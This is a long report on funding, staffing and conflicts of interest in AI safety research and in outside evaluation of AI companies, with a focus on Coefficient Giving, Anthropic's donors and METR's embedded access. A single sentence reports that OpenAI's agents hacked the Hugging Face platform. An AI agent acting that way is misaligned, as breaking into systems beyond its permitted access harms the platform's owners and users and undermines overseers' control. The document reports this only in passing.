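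Even complete disclosure may not help readers much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Their guesses were less accurate than those of people who knew nothing about the conflict.

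Readers can also overcorrect. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, whether its methods were strong or weak. Professional reviewers may hardly react. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues describe an experiment at a medical journal in which reviewers gave papers similar ratings whether or not they saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations.

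These experiments were about coins and medicine, and readers of AI papers may behave differently, but they are likely to face the same difficulty. Readers can learn from a declaration that an author has taken a company's money, but not how much the money changed the result or in which direction, so they have to guess how far to adjust.

Abdalla and Abdalla therefore prefer sequestration, by which they mean ending or sharply reducing the financial ties. This would hinder critical work on AI, much of which requires data and systems that only the companies can provide. To address this, they propose a law that would force companies to open their systems to academics who take no company money.

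## How large donors shape the AI safety field

An academic who refused all company money, as Abdalla and Abdalla recommend, would still need funding from elsewhere. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under human control, that funding often comes from philanthropists, only a handful of whom give on a large scale. Many of these large donors sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Some also bought shares in Anthropic when it was a start-up.

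### How grants build a field

A donor who decides that a problem is neglected usually has to pay to train people, through courses, scholarships and fellowships, before paying for results. The graduates take jobs at research groups that the same donor supports, or at AI companies. After a few years they know the subject better than almost anyone, so the donor asks them to judge proposals and hires some to choose grants. People who think the field has picked the wrong problem seldom apply, so nobody has to turn them away. This is much like the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, with a donor in place of the company.

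The AI safety field was tiny in its early years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave $30 million to OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually candid, and few people in 2017 knew enough about AI risk to advise a funder. Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

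The field has grown since, but few people choose its grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, cites a review that found a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior. In a May 2026 job notice, Coefficient expected one new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It also planned to look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, so its staff increasingly decide which organisations should exist.

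The founder of one small research group, Coordinal Research, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million, so he is not a neutral source. But larger groups also depend on a few grants. The revenue of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and it relied on its savings. The drop may only reflect accounting, since American charities often record a multi-year grant in full in the year it is promised. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood got $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate.

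In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and concern about human extinction, that sustain one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Members then carry their ideas into companies, universities and government. The study explains how a shared outlook can spread without anyone enforcing it, but it does not measure how much of that outlook came from the donors. Some of it came before the large grants, since people wrote about AI catastrophe when hardly anyone would pay them to.

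Anthropic employees and the effective altruism movement still have close social ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

### How much the donors give

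Coefficient is the largest funder. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started it and have supplied most of its money, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and has given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to an Associated Press report, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025, and it was on track for $2 billion.

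Most of this money goes to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient and its predecessor have directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding in the field. Elsewhere it gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for every cause, which is wrong, so its percentage should also be treated with some caution. But Coefficient itself admitted in an October 2025 post, quoted by Transformer, that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

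Public money can go to the same priorities as large donors' money. The US National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million programme on AI safety in formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who preferred a government grant to a billionaire's could still receive money from both.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller. It gave away $34.33 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written site whose figures are best treated as approximate. For 2026 the fund planned to give $20–40 million. About half would go through a main track with six assessors, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Each assessor rates the value of giving each applicant more money, and an algorithm divides the budget, favouring projects that at least one assessor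 strongly supports. This gives an unusual proposal a better chance than a majority vote would. Tallinn's published priorities "play a guiding role", according to the fund's FAQ, as reposted by Granted AI, but assessors may depart from them.

Money from the AI companies' own shares could soon far exceed all of this funding. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and held 26% of it in late 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). One of the foundation's main causes is making AI safer for society. Its conflict of interest is clearer than any other donor's because it oversees the company whose shares make up most of its known wealth.

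Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. If AI safety groups received only 1% of that, they would get over three times the $336 million attributed to Coefficient. But the pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders can keep control of Anthropic while they give. They jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each founder can sell or donate 98% of their other stock before losing a say in how that share is voted (Mint, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares that two charities hold, according to company filings (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

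About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The company matches gifts of shares by up to three to one, so an employee who gives $1 million in stock can bring a charity $4 million. Most staff can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. It is unknown how much of the money will go to AI safety.

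### Fellowships and journalism

Some grants pay for people who advise legislators. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy had put nearly $3 million into the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in federal agencies and in congressional offices that were preparing AI legislation. Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. That may well be true, but people who already worry about such risks have more reason to apply. A congressional office with a small staff and no AI expert will also find it hard to refuse an expert it doesn't have to pay.

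Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If a donor's money makes a Horizon fellow suspect, Google's money should make these fellows suspect too. In both cases, the elected member still decides how to vote.

Berger expects the influence to reach further. He told Smith that the experts philanthropy now pays for are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". A regulator that hired them would gain skilled staff, most of whom would have learned the subject within one school of thought.

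The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains and supports reporters and publishes Transformer. Coefficient has given Tarbell $3.7 million in two awards and had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026). Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting. Transformer's article on the Anthropic money offers some support for this. It names Coefficient as Transformer's primary funder and includes an activist's accusation that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests, which a donor with control over the article would probably have cut.

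Donors can influence coverage without editing the stories, because they help decide which subjects have a full-time reporter. Even if each story is accurate, readers then see more stories about dangerous models than they otherwise would. Donor-funded reporting is also common outside AI. For example, the Associated Press report on Anthropic's windfall carries a notice that the Lilly Endowment, a large foundation, helps pay for the agency's coverage of philanthropy.

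### Who owns what in Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first large funding round, a $124 million Series A led by Tallinn, in May 2021, and named Moskovitz among the other investors. In April 2022 it raised $580 million in a Series B led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Anthropic's list of investors in that round included Tallinn but not Moskovitz. Later accounts differ in how they cover Moskovitz. Longterm Wiki says he also invested in an earlier seed round and guesses that he invested $20–50 million in all, while *Who Funds the Watchdogs* discusses Tallinn's investment but omits Moskovitz's. The essay also reports that Tallinn is an observer on Anthropic's board.

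In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit that they have not named. Protos, citing Forbes, dates the transfer to early in the year, values the shares at $500 million and gives the holding as up to 0.8% of the company. Longterm Wiki dates the transfer to November, possibly because Forbes published its estimate then, and treats the $500 million as only part of the couple's stake. If $500 million was 0.8% of Anthropic, the company was worth about $62 billion. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about three times as much by September, so $500 million is probably what the shares were worth when the couple transferred them.

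Outsiders don't know whether the nonprofit has sold any of the Anthropic shares. Good Ventures' latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but groups its private investments into broad categories and doesn't mention Anthropic. Berger has written that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is Dario's sister and Karnofsky's wife. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led work on its revised safety policy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient's grants since joining.

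### Whether "no personal benefit" settles it

In a post that drew nearly 5 million views in September 2026, Kevin Bass accused Moskovitz of paying for frightening stories about AI to raise the value of his Anthropic shares. Moskovitz answered that the shares "are entirely in our foundation" and bring him "no personal benefit". Protos did not check Bass's claims. The investment and the grants are real, but nobody has produced evidence of the motive Bass alleged, and it is far from obvious that stories about a company's products being dangerous raise its value.

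Moskovitz's reply addresses the charge that he is enriching himself, but not the interest of the foundation, whose budget still depends on Anthropic's value. If the foundation kept the full 0.8%, its stake would be worth about $12 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than all the assets in Good Ventures' latest filing. A law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would then leave the foundation with $1.2 billion less for future grants. The real holding is probably smaller, since 0.8% is an upper limit and new investors dilute old ones. Even so, the people who run the foundation and those who hope for its grants have some reason to want Anthropic to do well, as does a malaria charity if part of the money goes there.

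A donor who spends his own money as he likes has a stake in the debate but, like a paid lobbyist, not always a conflict of interest. Coefficient is in a different position because other wealthy donors who use its free advice rely on it to be impartial, as do legislators who believe a Coefficient-funded group is independent of the AI companies. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* reports that Coefficient has offered this advice since November 2025.

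The simplest remedy would be for the unnamed nonprofit to sell its Anthropic shares and announce the sale. Recipients could also cap how much they take from large donors. GiveWell (2017) limits support from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses, but a young research group with no other donor could hardly operate under such a cap. Recipients can also refuse some gifts. METR, which tests frontier models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Tarbell accepts no personal gifts from employees of frontier developers. When Transformer asked in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on such gifts. A ban on employees' gifts would not cover money given through a foundation with Anthropic shares.

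### Financial interest or shared belief

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A financial stake in Anthropic is one possible reason, but a grantmaker with no stake might also turn her down, believing that a pause is unattainable or that street protests will alienate legislators.

These donors clearly believed in AI risk before they had a financial stake in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic shares cannot explain why it chose the subject. Tallinn was also funding research on the danger long before he invested in the company. A donor who cared only about the share price would have little reason to support strict safety rules and might well prefer groups that lobby against regulation. Transformer expects those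 groups to get very little from Anthropic's staff.

A donor's beliefs can be a concern even without a financial motive, because they influence everyone who wants a grant. Bero and Grundy's case for leaving belief out of the definition of a conflict of interest is therefore weaker for donors than for researchers. Belief and money have also become hard to separate, because the people who invested in Anthropic or went to work there were those who trusted it, and they have become rich as a result. Karnofsky has argued, perhaps correctly, for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, but he would also lose money if they slowed down.

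The two explanations lead to different predictions about later grants. The predictions below are inferences, and researchers could use grant databases to test most of them if donors disclosed what they own.

| What to check | If financial interest matters most | If shared belief matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to Anthropic's critics as the company's value rises | Fall, above all from donors who hold its shares | Change only when donors change their minds about the risk |
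| Grants from donors with similar beliefs but no Anthropic shares | Go to its critics more often | Go to much the same groups |
| Grants after a donor sells its shares | Include more of the company's critics | Stay much the same |
| Grants after a serious safety failure at Anthropic | Still avoid groups that want to restrain it | Shift towards those groups |

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, is some evidence against the simple view that donors' money buys favourable findings. Tallinn is its main funder, but it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It still ranks Anthropic first, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, so a sceptic could reply that a low score does no harm to a company whose rivals all score lower.

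On present evidence, belief explains why donors chose AI safety as a cause, and probably most of their choices within it. Financial interest is a more plausible influence on decisions about funding groups whose success would cost Anthropic a great deal, such as those that want a pause. It will also matter more once staff can give their shares away, because many of the new donors will have most of their wealth in one company.

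### Foundations that pay for work on present harms

Researchers who study biased algorithms, surveillance and job loss also rely on a small group of rich institutions. In November 2023 ten American foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Mozilla, announced more than $200 million for AI that serves the public. In October 2025 MacArthur and Omidyar Network led another group of ten in Humanity AI, a five-year programme worth $500 million. That is more than the $336 million attributed to Coefficient, but it also covers education, culture and democracy, so comparing the two totals does not establish that work on present harms is better funded.

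These grants build a field in the same way. Ford and MacArthur helped fund Timnit Gebru's research institute. They also supported The Markup, a news site that investigates harm from technology and began with $20 million from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. Ford and Mozilla ran a joint fellowship that placed technologists in advocacy groups. A young researcher who doubted that algorithms do much harm would be about as welcome in these organizations as someone who thought extinction absurd would be in an AI safety group.

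The foundations have financial interests too. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and most of that company's revenue has come from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Omidyar Network spends a fortune made at eBay. Ford and MacArthur fund their work from endowments, and any endowment invested broadly in American shares now holds a good deal of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia stock. A fall in technology shares would hurt nearly every American foundation. None of these four is known to depend on one AI developer as heavily as Anthropic's founders do, though Mozilla comes closest because of its income from Google.

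Belief probably explains most of their grants as well. Several of these foundations worked on civil rights or inequality long before they took up AI, and they tend to look for injustice in AI too. A fair test would be whether they renew the grants of researchers who find less harm than expected. Coefficient's critics propose a similar test when they ask whether it would fund someone who wants to stop Anthropic.

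The two groups of donors already overlap. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, a programme of just over $10 million. The fund's other backers included Tallinn, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Anthropic is now starting to fund work on AI's present harms. It has committed $200 million to dealing with AI's effects on jobs and 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* (2026) valued the fund at $75–100 billion before the company went public. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, and says the fund may pay people whose jobs AI has affected. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so unlike a foundation, it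 doesn't have to spend a minimum each year or publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". The largest grant available to an economist studying how many jobs Claude destroys may soon come from Anthropic.

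## Who funds and staffs the outside evaluators

A third-party evaluator usually can't begin without the cooperation of the company it tests, because unreleased models and the records of how staff trained them exist only on the company's computers. An economist, by contrast, can study job losses from public statistics whether or not Anthropic gives her a grant.

### How an evaluator comes to depend on the company

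The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside evaluators can confirm a company's results, try different methods and supply expertise the company lacks. In a typical test, the evaluator gives a model tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network and records how often it succeeds. An evaluator may also read the company's safety report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Results go out of date quickly, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of one system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

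The most obvious tie between an evaluator and the company is a fee, because an evaluator that depends on fees wants the company to hire it again. Free computing creates a similar but smaller tie, since thousands of test runs on a frontier model would otherwise be expensive. Access probably matters more than either, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back without saying why. It can also insist on approving the report before publication, or classify the awkward parts as trade secrets.

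Evaluators have the skills that AI companies want to hire, so a person writing a report on a company may hope to work there later. Donors who fund an evaluator may also own shares in the company being evaluated. Because the field is small, evaluators often know the people whose work they judge, which makes a harsh finding unpleasant to write even when no money is involved.

### METR's money, staff and rules

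METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known evaluator and is at the centre of the recent arguments. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, according to the news site Infobae. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, ran the team, which became a separate organisation in 2023. She is still its chief executive. METR is known mainly for measuring the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by itself, based on how long they take a human.

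METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the total at about $38 million for joint work with the research organisation RAND, of which METR would receive about $17 million. In August 2026 METR announced another $71 million in commitments, raised over six months. Protos doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, which is misleading because donors often spread a commitment over several years, and the next six months may not bring as much.

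METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of the companies it tests, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts together made up less than half of its funding. The change may be expensive, since Anthropic's staff will soon be among the richest potential donors in the field.

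METR accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning it can use their models without paying the usual charge per token (a small unit of text). It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies also subsidise its ordinary work. METR also gets some of its income from governments. UK AISI is among its supporters, and METR advises the European AI Office under a small contract.

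Many of METR's staff come from the companies it tests. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names Joe Benton, who had just arrived from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind. Ajeya Cotra, also on the technical staff, used to work at Open Philanthropy. Such an organisation would be hard to staff otherwise, because few people learn how frontier models work without having worked on them.

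METR disclosed in one report that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires staff to write down each possible conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This is a sensible test, although METR's own staff apply it.

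METR also has to keep secrets in return for access. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes mock interviews in which new staff practise answering sensitive questions, and says that some projects are kept confidential from other employees. METR could hardly get access to a company without such rules, but they mean its staff sometimes can't tell the public what they know about a developer.

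### The dispute over embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower AI development. Its first proposal was that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside teams with lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable organisation and committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

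Within days, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration on technology, questioned METR's independence because of its links to staff and investors connected with Anthropic. Infobae reported his criticism and added that there was no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions. METR's own list of employees confirms the staff links, but the investor links take longer to check.

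Kevin Bass, whom Protos identifies as a Substack author, made the most detailed version of the charge in the post that drew Moskovitz's reply about "no personal benefit". Bass (2026) argued that Anthropic's rising share price enriches Good Ventures, that Good Ventures pays for METR and for frightening journalism, and that METR therefore can't risk harming Anthropic. Some steps in his argument are stronger than others.

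| Link in Bass's argument | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a charitable vehicle | Documented, by his own statement and by Forbes |
| That vehicle is Good Ventures, and the shares are most of its portfolio | Not established: Forbes reported an unnamed nonprofit, and Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not name Anthropic |
| Good Ventures is the "overwhelming funder" of the field | Exaggerated: one estimate gives Coefficient, which directs most of its money, 30 to 40% of tracked AI safety funding |
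| The same money pays for the Tarbell Center | Partly documented: Coefficient supplied most of Tarbell's funding as of 2025, but nobody has traced it to Anthropic shares |
| The same money pays for METR | Not documented: METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, though it ends with "many others" |
| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | Contradicted by METR's account of its funding; the free tokens are the closest thing to pay |
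| METR therefore can't assess Anthropic honestly | An inference about motive, which only METR's published work can test |

Bass values the shares at more than $7.7 billion, which is 0.8% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026, but 0.8% was Forbes's upper limit. At that value, the stake would have been about 45% of Good Ventures' assets when Bass wrote, which is a large exposure to one company but not the majority he claimed. This estimate assumes that Good Ventures holds the shares, that they accounted for $500 million of the $10.1 billion in its latest filing, and that its other assets had kept their value. Under the same assumptions, the stake would have been more than half at Anthropic's valuation in November.

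The donors METR does name are better evidence of a possible conflict of interest. It thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who joined Tallinn in Anthropic's first large investment round. Its supporters also include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that Anthropic listed among its investors in September 2025. Some of these investors may have sold their shares, and it is unclear how much of METR's budget they supply. Still, METR's rule on donations covers employees but not shareholders, so it turns down $1,000 from an Anthropic engineer while accepting money from foundations and funds whose founders invested in the company.

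SE Gyges, who writes the Very Sane AI newsletter, was more concerned with personal relationships. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argued that METR staff would probably have to step aside if they were held to the standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. American regulators enforce a similar standard. In 2016, Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million after one of its partners became too friendly with a client's finance chief and another auditor had a romance with a client's chief accountant.

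The comparison makes accountants look better than they should in one respect, because the companies they audit pay them. Any accounting firm would therefore fail METR's rule on money, although METR would fail accountants' rules on personal ties. Whether money or personal ties matter more is partly a guess. A fee gives the whole firm a reason to please the client, while a friendship affects one person, whom the firm can take off the job. But if half the staff have friends at the company, the firm may have nobody left to assign.

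Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Rules about conflicts don't help with either problem.

METR states in its conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. On 14 October it also proposed conditions for the companies, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what the evaluators were not allowed to see. These conditions would make it harder for a company to control what an embedded team learns, but a company could still end the arrangement.

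### What Anthropic announced in October

That same week Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

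Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment really needs them.

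METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a real concession compared with what Reuters had described a few days earlier. An embarrassing finding about a failed safeguard, for example, would be hard to fit into a narrow category such as trade secrets, and METR could complain if Anthropic tried.

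Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one, which has the strongest rights. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. That may be ordinary caution with a new partner, but it also means that SecureBio is reviewing the work of a company that will then decide whether to expand its role.

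Anthropic also set out four conditions that an evaluator should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares if it covers only METR itself and not shares held by its donors. METR's operational independence is more doubtful, since its embedded team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, for as long as Anthropic allows. METR could survive without Anthropic, but that team could not do its job.

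The company compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admitted that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Protos had reported in September that the agreement with METR was for eight weeks. A team that hopes for an extension has some reason to be tactful, regardless of who pays its salaries.

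Size is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Both men work for companies that sell security services and could gain business from more outside testing.

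### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations including METR, has tried to define independence for the whole field. Its main critic is Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research. In late November, he mapped the connections among the forum's members, the AI companies and effective altruist charities in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). His example of someone moving between these groups was Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI, an academic centre funded by effective altruists and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce.

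People involved in the forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. He read all 19 pages looking for gaps and was not reassured (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

The clearest gap concerns employment. Evaluators must state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually require disclosures covering several years, and *PNAS* requires 48 months. Bak-Coleman found real cases. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and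 contributed to the safety document for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing is the most awkward case, because one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned of this from METR's own disclosures. Disclosure alone would not be enough under the American accounting profession's code, which requires a member of an audit team who is considering a job with the client to tell the firm and leave the audit.

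AEF-1 also bars a company from controlling the evaluator that tests it, but does not bar the company's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the other way round. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors, which inspect the company from the inside. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may still own part of it. If it does, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, though nothing suggests that the stake gives Anthropic control.

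To illustrate conflicts of interest involving family, friends and colleagues, Bak-Coleman invents a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal her shares. Siblings matter more in AI than this example might suggest. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, for instance, co-founded Anthropic.

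He makes the same complaint about donors, who can hold undisclosed stakes in the companies being tested. This is the gap that matters most for METR, and it would be among the easiest to close, by requiring evaluators to ask every large donor about investments in AI developers and publish the answers. Some donors would refuse, and the evaluator would then have to decide whether to accept their money.

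An evaluator that wants to be invited to test a company's next model has a reason to be gentle with the current one. Disclosing this conflict would tell readers nothing new, because every evaluator has the same conflict with every company. Removing it would require an outside guarantee, such as a law or contract that secures access for several years regardless of the findings.

AEF-1 does have a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. This arguably covers job talks, siblings and donors without naming each one, but people tend to judge their own conflicts leniently, and specific questions leave less room for that. The forum does not seem to have published a reply to these objections.

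Bak-Coleman's broader argument is weaker than his reading of the clauses. He asks readers to imagine the same network with oil companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Like the tobacco comparison, this provokes a reaction but doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong. He would fairly reply that public trust also depends on appearances. But if nobody who has worked in AI or taken philanthropic money counted as independent, very few people would be able to do the work.

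### Other ways to pay for outside checks

Apollo Research, another evaluator, wrote in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Those industries have a mixed record.

American law requires listed companies to hire and pay outside auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Andersen collapsed too. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. It also made the lead partner on an audit step down after five years, and barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked on the firm's audit of that company within the past year. In Europe, the Digital Services Act already applies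 similar rules to the largest online platforms, which must pay for a yearly audit by a firm that has not sold them related services in the previous 12 months.

Credit rating agencies are a more worrying precedent. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid for the grades. A bank selling mortgage securities could choose whichever agency offered the highest ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. METR takes no fee, so it lacks the agencies' most direct motive to be lenient. But AI companies choose who reviews them, as experts complained to Reuters, and an evaluator known for harshness could be invited less often.

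AI companies could fund evaluations without each choosing its own evaluator by pooling their money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable to support the field and proposes a common fund, paid for by frontier developers and started by the Frontier Model Forum. The existing AI Safety Fund applies the idea on a small scale to research grants. The danger is that the industry body running the fund could choose evaluators that suit the industry as a whole.

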